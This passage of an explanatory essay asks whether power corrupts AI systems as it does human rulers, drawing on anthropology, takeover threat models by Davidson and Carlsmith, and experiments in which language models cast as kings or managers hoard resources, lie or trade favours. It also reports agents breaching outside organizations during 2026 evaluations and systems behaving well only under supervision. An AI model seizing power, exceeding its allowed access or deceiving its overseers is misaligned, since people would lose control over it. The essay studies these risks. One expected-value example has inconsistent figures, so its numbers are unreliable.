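Yudkowsky thought he had noticed this capacity in himself. After a reporter wrote an unfair article about him, he wrote his own account, and it occurred to him that he could make the reporter look bad without anyone challenging him. The thought gave him a rush of pleasure that took a few minutes to fade. He concluded that people can resist the temptation, especially if they recognize it.

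The next day, in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, he applied the idea to AI. He argued that the tendency to be corrupted by power is a specific biological adaptation and would not appear by itself in the code of a "Friendly AI". So someone who prominently warns about AI risk rejects the most direct version of the analogy with human rulers, though he expects disaster for other reasons.

His conclusion applies only to a Friendly AI, one whose designers have already given it good aims, so it doesn't imply that AI systems in general would be safe with power. He was also writing about code, whereas developers now train AI systems, largely on human writing.

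### How foraging bands deal with bullies

Yudkowsky's story depends on chiefs, but he acknowledged that hunter-gatherers tend not to have them. In *Hierarchy in the Forest*, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm (1999) argues that until about 12,000 years ago, people lived in bands where everyone took part in decisions and nobody dominated others outside the family. In his view, they kept it that way on purpose, with individually weak members combining to control anyone who tried to dominate them. Boehm (1993) describes this arrangement in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* as followers dominating their leaders.

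A band of this kind typically has 20 to 30 members. According to *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies*, its members discourage a would-be ruler with ridicule, ostracism, shunning and exile, and sometimes they kill him. A man who grabbed wives and meat was risking his life, so it seems doubtful that this reliably benefited him.

Marriage patterns also count against the story. *Variation in Male Reproductive Longevity across Traditional Societies* reports polygyny rates of 4 to 6.3% in three hunter-gatherer groups, compared with 79.8% among the Turkana, who herd livestock. Among the BaYaka, who forage in Central Africa, men with several wives did have more reproductive success. But when Chaudhary, Salali and colleagues (2015) tested whether these men were taller, stronger or more popular, in *Polygyny without wealth*, only popularity seemed to matter. If the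 BaYaka are typical, popularity helped male foragers have many children more than intimidation did.

However, Boehm thinks that people tend to dominate others as well as resent being dominated, so he doesn't consider them egalitarian by nature. In his view, a band has to keep suppressing bullies because new ones keep appearing. The tendency to dominate could be much older than the bands. In *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression*, the anthropologist Richard Wrangham assumes that the species from which modern humans descend had alpha males, who won their position by fighting and fathered more young than their rivals. Chimpanzees and gorillas still live this way.

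Whether our ancestors were egalitarian is also disputed. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* (2026) points to forager societies that were far from equal, including some on the Pacific Northwest coast that kept slaves. If there were many such societies, power may have benefited those who held it more often than Boehm believes.

Research on foragers makes the idea of the honest young rebel look speculative, but humans may still have inherited a taste for dominance. The research also suggests that human ancestors behaved well partly because their whole band watched them. This matters for AI because an AI system also learns good conduct from people who watch it.

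### Rulers who lived plainly

Robespierre and Lenin lived plainly, and neither is known to have had children, yet both presided over large numbers of executions. Their cases count against the idea that an appetite for wives, meat and comfort is the main cause of corruption, because if it were, the worst rulers should be the most self-indulgent.

Yudkowsky answers that evolution gave people appetites rather than a conscious plan to have descendants, so a man may enjoy power without wanting a palace. But this makes the appetite much harder to detect. A ruler who clings to office because he enjoys it behaves much like one who stays because he thinks the revolution will fail without him.

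Austere rulers are a more worrying precedent for AI than greedy ones. A system with no appetites could still resemble Robespierre if it had a goal, was sure it was right, and saw certain people as obstacles.

### What training rewards

Like natural selection, ordinary life often rewards people for selfishness, since nobody can see a person's thoughts or watch him all day. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) that AI developers can do better. They can monitor a system constantly during training, examine some of its reasoning, and reward it for being kind, honest and open-minded far more often than anyone rewards a child. Davidson thought the AI systems of the time were already nicer and more patient than most people.

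Davidson notes that developers reward a system for *appearing* nice and helpful. As systems take on work that people can't easily check, developers may increasingly reward them for tricking their supervisors. The advantage he describes therefore depends on how well developers can see what they are rewarding.

Davidson's second caveat is about training tasks. He expects developers to run short of internet text and train future systems mostly on automated tasks scored by a program, such as games and software engineering. Such training would favour habits like making steady progress, using resources well, and avoiding anything the task doesn't require. These habits aren't selfish, but a system that cares mainly about finishing tasks might not care about much of what people value. Davidson suggests instead training a coding system inside a simulated company, where it deals with colleagues and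 customers, and people sometimes check how well it treated them.

His title raises a further complication. He asks whether a human or an AI system would do more harm after taking over the world, and the average human or system is the wrong one to consider, because most would never try. An invented example shows why this matters. Score everyone's values so that humans average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and AI systems average 1 with a standard deviation of 3. The systems are better on average, but people know less about what they will be like. Suppose that only those scoring below −2 would seize power, and that both sets of scores follow a bell curve:

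| | Average score | Share below −2 | Average score of those below −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0 | 2% | −2.4 |
| AI systems | 1 | 16% | −3.6 |

The systems that seize power are worse than the humans who do, even though a typical system is better than a typical human.

Davidson doesn't think this settles the matter. Whether a system seizes power probably depends less on how good its goals are than on whether it respects the law and lets people correct it. Developers might fail to teach it to do these things and still give it decent goals. He also expects the humans who seize power to be unusually bad, since they are more likely to be self-obsessed and may be vengeful or sadistic.

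In what he calls a rough research note, he leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. Even if he is right, a system with better aims than a dictator's could still see those aims fail when it gains power. His argument does show that developers have some control over whether a system shares one cause of human selfishness, a long history of being rewarded for it.

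### Learning from human writing

A language model might learn a human weakness that Yudkowsky's transistors could not inherit. It first learns to predict text, most of which people wrote. To predict what a dictator in a biography will do next, it has to learn how dictators behave. If someone then gives the model authority, it might act as dictators usually do in that text.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith gives a more general reason to expect human patterns. He points out that a language model learns concepts such as honesty and harmlessness before developers try to shape its motives. Natural selection could not turn reproductive fitness into a goal in this way, because early humans had no concept of it. So when developers reward honest behaviour, the model may well become motivated by something close to the human idea of honesty.

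He also notes that some systems had already deceived people or resisted being shut down, but mostly for reasons a person could recognize, such as finishing a task or being helpful, or because they had slipped into a familiar character. He had not seen a system go badly wrong in pursuit of a strange long-term goal, though he warned that this could change fast.

Still, learning a human concept is different from acquiring a human motive. A system can understand honesty without caring about it. Carlsmith calls a motive "human-like" if it is built from human concepts. By that definition, a machine that wanted only paperclips would count as human-like if its concept of a paperclip matched people's, even though it would have no desire for flattery or revenge.

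The training text also contains good examples, such as Washington giving up power, and people who write about tyrants such as Nero usually condemn them. Davidson accepts that the text includes a great deal of selfishness and malice, but he expects later training to reward only better conduct. Experiments are needed to find out how much of the selfishness and malice remains after that training.

Human writing also gives a distorted picture of power, because restraint leaves little evidence. A model that learned from books how powerful people behave might therefore expect more corruption than there is. It could act on that expectation without taking pleasure in power.

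Yudkowsky's conclusion is less secure than it was in 2008 because AI systems now learn partly by imitating human text. Even if corruption by power is a biological adaptation, a system without the biology might copy the behaviour. It might equally copy people's disapproval of that behaviour, and the content of the training text alone can't show which would influence it more.

### Causes that need no biology

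Staying in power is useful both to a thief who wants to steal more and to a reformer who wants to finish his reforms. It would also be useful to an AI system with almost any long-term aim.

Whether a system acts on this depends on what else it wants. Carlsmith considers four things: how much the system wants the power, how much it dislikes the steps needed to get it, how badly it wants to avoid a failed attempt, and how content it is with its best honest option. Suppose it values success at 50, failure at −60 and its best honest option at 20, and dislikes the necessary steps by 10. If its chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth

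*50p − 60(1 − p) − 10*

Suppose a system values a successful attempt to seize power at 40, a failed attempt at −70, and behaving at 20. With an even chance of success, the attempt has an expected value of −15, so the system behaves. With a 90% chance, the expected value is 29, so the system makes the attempt. Its values are the same in both cases. Carlsmith compares this effect of greater opportunity to the saying that power corrupts.

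The same calculation shows how good conduct could survive. If the system disliked the necessary steps by 40 instead of 10, an attempt would be worth only 10 even if success were certain, so the system would keep to its honest option. Carlsmith expects such dislikes to need careful balancing because, for example, a system that would do anything to avoid the slightest risk of lying might be useless.

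A clever system might also find a way to take power that avoids the steps it dislikes. Presidents who want to stay past a term limit do something similar when they amend the constitution instead of ignoring it.

The other cause of corruption that doesn't require biology is good behavior that depends on supervision. Brazilian mayors stole less while voters could still punish them, and foragers were watched by their whole band. An AI system learns to behave well while people or programs score its actions, so it may learn to do so only when someone might check. As in the King Lear problem, its training record wouldn't reveal this. One reader of Carlsmith's essay gave the example of a system that pursues only high scores, which would work well as long as it couldn't escape control.

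The danger from a trained system could be greater than the human record suggests, for two reasons. First, people who gain power keep whatever sympathy and conscience they had before, while a trained system's good conduct might depend only on its training. Second, human rulers remain partly constrained because they need generals and officials to carry out their orders, can't watch everyone, and eventually die. A system that could copy itself and do its own work might escape all of these limits. It wouldn't need to buy supporters, which removes one motive for plunder, but it would also have no supporters who could refuse an order.

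Humans have also had few opportunities to gain power at almost no risk. Many rulers who behaved moderately may have done so because they thought their chances of success were closer to 50% than 90%. If so, judging by their conduct would lead us to underestimate the danger from a system with better chances.

On the other hand, developers can supervise a system in ways that no one can supervise a ruler. Carlsmith describes having people check a small random sample of a system's real work. If the system can't tell which cases they will check, it can't identify a case in which it could do harm unobserved. Brazil similarly chose towns to audit by public lottery, and auditors still found corruption in most of them, so random checks don't guarantee good behavior. They also stop working if the system becomes powerful enough to ignore the results.

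### How strange can a safe system be?

Evidence about people, whether reassuring or worrying, may not apply to a system whose motives are very unlike a person's. Carlsmith thinks it is quite possible that even systems that learned from human text will have such motives. In his view, whether this makes them dangerous depends on what people want the motives to do.

He imagines one system that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs in certain other cases. The second system would not necessarily seize power. Two honest people also disagree about odd cases, and one can still trust both in most situations. The danger depends on whether honesty and schmonesty differ in a case where the system could do great harm.

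Carlsmith thinks small flaws matter less in a motive that rules out certain actions than in a goal that a system pursues without limit. In his example, a slightly wrong idea of a cat is usually good enough for recognizing one in an unfamiliar photograph, but trying to produce the most cat-like image possible might push that idea to an absurd extreme. So he thinks developers should aim for systems that refuse to seize power, rather than one they could safely trust to run the world.

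Yudkowsky recommended a similar refusal to humans in 2008. He argued that because people judge their own fitness to rule unreliably, they should follow a rule against cheating to seize power, even when cheating seems best for everyone. He thought a society of AI systems with accurate judgement would not need such rules. Carlsmith wants AI systems to have them anyway, because nobody yet knows how to give a system aims good enough to make the rules unnecessary.

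Carlsmith's comparison with photographs is weaker when a system has a reason to deceive, because an image classifier gains nothing by hiding its mistakes. He says he is very worried about such deception.

### Decent people with too much power

Carlsmith applies the usual worry about AI to humans in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024). Yudkowsky and others argue that if a very powerful system pursues slightly wrong values as hard as it can, the result will be nearly worthless. They reason that two sets of values may agree about all the familiar options, but a powerful system can choose from a far larger range, and the best option under one set may be no better than a random one under the other.

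This argument also applies to people. Carlsmith compares people who want to maximize happiness with people who care only about reducing suffering. They agree about most everyday matters, such as helping the sick. With unlimited power, the first group might fill the universe with bliss, while the second might prefer it empty. Each could see the other's ideal future as a catastrophe, even though power has corrupted neither group. By the same reasoning, a person couldn't safely trust even his own future self, whose values might have shifted a little.

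Carlsmith doesn't accept that last conclusion. He thinks many humans would do much better with such power than a machine that maximized paperclips, and he suspects something in the reasoning is wrong or incomplete. One possibility is that people's values would converge with enough reflection, but he points out that nobody has shown this.

One of his readers objected that if it is bad for a person when beings with different values gain power, then ordinary population growth should be bad too, yet few people would be better off on an Earth of 800 million than on one of 8 billion. Another reader, in the thread *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, replied that people in ordinary life want many of the same things and mostly do care about each other, and that the trouble comes when one of them can remake the world alone. The first reader thought self-interest, trade and law explained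 more of people's good behaviour than kindness did.

The second reader is right that population growth is a poor test, since adding billions of people gives none of them absolute power. But both explanations of ordinary good behaviour could fail in a world with one all-powerful ruler. Trade and law would no longer restrain him, and he would have to rely on his kindness to settle questions that no kind person has ever faced.

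Carlsmith concludes that the problem is partly about the balance of power. People have never had identical values, and they live together partly because checks and balances keep them from having to find out what each would do as a dictator. He adds that even if many AI systems competed and no single one ruled, people would probably fare badly if none of the systems cared about them and people had no power of their own.

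Even without any human weakness, a trained system could be dangerous if it had imperfect aims and enough power to pursue them without limit. Human history offers little direct evidence about this danger, because even Stalin could not rearrange the world as he pleased.

### The causes compared

The ratings below are judgements, not measurements, and the causes can act together.

| Possible cause | Strength of the human evidence | Likely presence in a trained system |
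|---|---|---|
| Evolved appetite for dominance | Moderate. Apes and foraging bands suggest it exists, but austere rulers did great harm without obvious greed | Unlikely to arise by itself, though a system could copy the behaviour |
| Past rewards for selfishness | Moderate. Selfishness often pays, but its effect on later rulers is hard to trace | Depends on the training, and likelier where developers can't judge the work |
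| Imitation of other people | Moderate. Hastings learned to govern in India, and the invaders of the Chatham Islands followed their own customs | Likely for human concepts, uncertain for human weaknesses |
| Usefulness of power for almost any aim | Fairly strong. Many dictators pack the army in their first year, and presidents find ways around term limits | Likely in systems with long-term aims, unless other motives outweigh it |
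| Good conduct that depends on supervision | Strong. Brazilian mayors stole more once voters could not punish them | Plausible by default, and hard to rule out by watching the system |
| Need to reward supporters | Moderate. Rulers who depend on a few people tend to pay them off | Weak in a system that needs nobody's help |
| Imperfect aims with unlimited power | Weak. No human has had that much power | Likely, though how much harm small flaws would do is unknown |

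## What happens when language models are given power over others?

Experimenters can put a language model in charge of others and record what it does, which gives better evidence than an argument about causes. Few have done this, and most existing studies either change something else along with the power, such as the pay, or never observe the same models without power.

### Bosses and kings

The most direct test adapts an earlier experiment on people, which Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, ran on eleven models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and others. Four copies of one model share a pool worth $120 for up to twelve rounds. Each copy can normally take up to $30 a round. Whatever remains then doubles, up to the original $120, but if less than $12 remains, the pool is gone for good. A copy that takes *z* from a pool that ends the round at *R* earns

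*z/3 + R/4*

A copy that takes an extra $12 earns $4 but loses $3 from its share of what remains, for a net gain of $1. Each of the other three loses $3.

Borah ran four versions, five times per model. His percentages imply these totals:

| Version | Runs in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds |
|---|---|
| Four equals choose at the same time | 52 of 55 |
| A boss sees what the others took and chooses last, up to $30 | 36 of 55 |
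| A king chooses last and can take everything left | 15 of 55 |
| A king can also lie to the others about the size of the pool | 7 of 55 |

The results got worse each time the leader gained power. (Runs of the same model were often nearly identical, so this is closer to eleven cases than to fifty-five.) But a pool can collapse because of the followers as well as the leader. GPT-5's pool survived every run under a boss and none under a king, yet its bosses and kings took about the same share of what the others had left (37.3% and 37.5%). The followers, however, took more than a sustainable share in 8% of their turns under a boss and 64% under a king, often reasoning that restraint was futile if the king could take the rest. Schaerer and colleagues warned about this problem in human experiments, where researchers tend to attribute every difference to the powerful.

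In other models, the king was clearly to blame. Mistral Large 3's leader took 35% as boss and 100% as king. The 35% was probably close to the most that the $30 limit allowed, so the boss may have been no more restrained than the king. Gemini 3.1 Flash's leader took 35% as boss but only 15% as king, and the pool survived every run.

GPT-4o's pool also survived every run under a king, but the king's restraint looks more like patience than concern for the others. Like Thompson's machine, which bought zinc only while buying was profitable, the king held back only while it had a reason to. Until the eleventh round, it took about $15 a round and explained that this kept the pool full for later. In the last round, it took about $75 because there were no later rounds to save for. The extra $60 earned the king $5 and cost each of the others $15. The others reasoned the same way in that round, but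 none of them could take more than $30.

Many of the kings that emptied the pool also reduced their own earnings. With a GPT-4o-mini king, the whole group earned an average of $42, compared with $1,032 when the four were equals. Even if the king had kept all $42, it would have earned far more from a quarter of the larger sum, so its behavior looks more like bad judgement than corruption. GPT-4o-mini did well on a separate quiz about whether to take the maximum at once or preserve the pool, so it could recognize the better plan but did not follow it.

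Borah's instructions may have contributed too. Borah told ordinary participants that everyone in their society depended on the pool, but left this out of the instructions for bosses and kings, and told the king that he had a sovereign right to take any amount. When Borah repeated the king version with neutral labels such as "Agent D" for two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, their behaviour hardly changed. The word "king" therefore probably didn't cause the result in those two models, but the test doesn't clearly rule out an effect from the rest of the wording.

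In the original experiment, 19 human kings took $18.16 on average. In the first round, GPT-4o's kings took $17.40 and o3's took $12.60, while Llama 3.3's took $60 and GPT-4o-mini's took $72.60. The human kings played only one round and had no future pool to protect, so a model that took the same amount with eleven rounds left was showing less restraint.

The kings who could lie gave a false figure in 108 of the 115 rounds that Borah analysed. But their instructions expressly allowed it and the peasants knew the figure might be false, so their lying was more like bluffing at cards.

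### Managers, ministers and guards

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of five agents, each a copy of one of six models. Every round, each agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common fund, which grew by 60% before everyone shared it equally. In some versions, one agent was a manager who saw what each of the others gave and could reward or fine them at its own expense.

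Without a manager, Grok 3 contributed in only 16% of rounds. Yet groups managed by Grok earned nearly as much as groups managed by Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the best managers. Grok's conduct seems to have improved with power, but a selfish manager also has good reason to make others contribute. A worker who gives all 20 tokens adds 6.4 to the manager's own income, and these managers could not take workers' tokens for themselves.

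When the manager's job came with a salary, the number of models that privately offered favours for votes rose from two to five, and only GPT-4o never did so. These models were competing for power rather than abusing it, and they were following instructions, since Seyedin and colleagues had told every agent to maximize its own earnings.

Claude, GPT-4o and Grok also broke between 2% and 4.3% of their promises about contributions when managers could punish anonymously, but kept their promises when everyone could see the punishments. These figures include workers as well as managers. They come from about five trials per setup, with no estimate of chance variation, so differences this small mean little.

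Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, had models play institutions such as a treasury or a parliament under three invented systems of government. Another language model then looked for abuses in the transcripts. The percentages below are the runs with at least one clear abuse of authority or exchange of favours:

| Model | "Communist" | "Socialist" | "Federal" |
|---|---|---|---|
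| GPT-5-mini | 75% | 30% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Every agent had authority, so the study can't show whether authority caused the abuse. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the system of government usually matters more than the model. The "socialist" version, which spread oversight more widely, did have the lowest rates of abuse for most models. But GPT-5-mini did worst under the "communist" version and Claude under the "federal" one.

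The table also gives only mixed support for the idea that more capable models behave worse. Among the Qwen models, abuse rose with size up to 4 billion parameters and then fell slightly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is almost certainly more capable than any of them, had the lowest rates in two of the three systems. On a related question, *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) reports that larger models were less prone to harmful obedience when another agent held power over them.

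*I Want to Break Free!* (Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study inspired by the Stanford prison experiment, had language models play a guard and a prisoner in 2,000 conversations. Two of the five models kept mixing up the roles, so the results come from the other three. Their conversations often turned hostile, even when the guard had no assigned personality. Still, Llama 3's guards granted an extra hour in the yard in 65% of the conversations where the prisoner wanted one. The study did not include conversations between equals. Some of its prompts also mentioned the Stanford experiment, which hinted to the guards how to act, much as the human guards in that experiment had received instructions.

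The cleanest comparison concerns status rather than power. In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) had two copies of GPT-4.1 nano rate film reviews, then described one as a senior expert and team leader and the other as a junior trainee. When they saw each other's ratings, the senior copy moved towards its partner's rating in 24% of trials and the junior copy in 59%. These short descriptions were enough to make identical models behave differently, although deferring on a film review harms nobody. The effect disappeared when the senior title went to a weaker model.

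### Power inside a prompt

A model that takes everything when cast as king may be imitating the kings in the human writing it learned from. Neutral labels help only a little, because a model could recognize a textbook game without them. *PAVE* (2026) describes a study in which GPT models gave escalating shocks in a version of Milgram's experiment, but their training data probably included accounts of the original. A system that acts like a tyrant whenever someone puts it in charge is dangerous even if it is playing a part, though it might behave quite differently under a different job description.

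A model may also recognize that someone is testing it, which could bias the results either way. It might behave better because its makers have rewarded good conduct in similar tests, or worse because it treats the situation as a game in which nobody gets hurt.

The most serious problem with these studies is that nothing was at stake. Borah's kings earned imaginary dollars at the expense of other copies of themselves, while the Swiss leaders took home real money at other people's expense. The experimenters could also read everything the kings wrote and stop the experiment at any time. These kings therefore had no power, if power means control over outcomes that matter to others, with little fear of sanction.

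### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

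Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

Unlike the simulations, these incidents had real victims. They are evidence about how agents behave in unforeseen circumstances rather than about whether power corrupts, because nobody had put the agents in charge of anything. The agents' skills worked outside the test, but whatever should have kept them inside it did not, much like the robot that could find its way around the office but shredded the documents. If METR is right about the motive, the OpenAI agents may have kept the aim they had in the evaluation and pursued it somewhere their developers never intended.

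### A better test

A more informative study would give a model authority over something real. For example, the model could allocate computing time and money among a team of people and other agents, with a budget that rises from nothing to $100, then $10,000. At each level, it would have the chance to favour its own project unfairly, in a way the experimenters could reverse.

A test of how power affects a model's conduct would have to vary the model's authority and keep everything else the same. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) shows that this is feasible. It compares teams that have identical roles, prompts, tools, models and data, and differ only in a single link of authority. The study measures the quality of the teams' work rather than their conduct, but the same design could measure both.

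Studies should vary supervision separately from authority. A study that raised a model's budget and relaxed the checks at the same time couldn't show which change mattered. The possible gain from misconduct should also stay the same, because otherwise greater authority would bring greater temptation, as it did for some of the Swiss leaders.

The experimenters could then hold authority fixed and test successive, more capable models from the same developer. This would test the thesis more directly than raising one model's authority, which tests whether the model behaves like a human ruler. If newer models behaved worse with the same authority, that would be stronger evidence for the thesis than historical cases of rulers behaving badly. Good behaviour from newer models would count against it, though Soares expects systems to look good before the sharp left turn.

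People who score the model's conduct should not know which model they are judging or how much authority it had. Experimenters should also try several neutral wordings of each instruction so that the result doesn't depend on one phrase. *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) does this in its study of models that divide money.

The study would also need far more than five runs per condition. A model that misbehaves in one run out of ten has a 59% chance of not misbehaving in any of five runs (0.9⁵ = 0.59), but only about a 0.5% chance over fifty runs.

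Even this study would not solve the King Lear problem, since a model might behave well only because it knew the experimenters could reverse its decisions.
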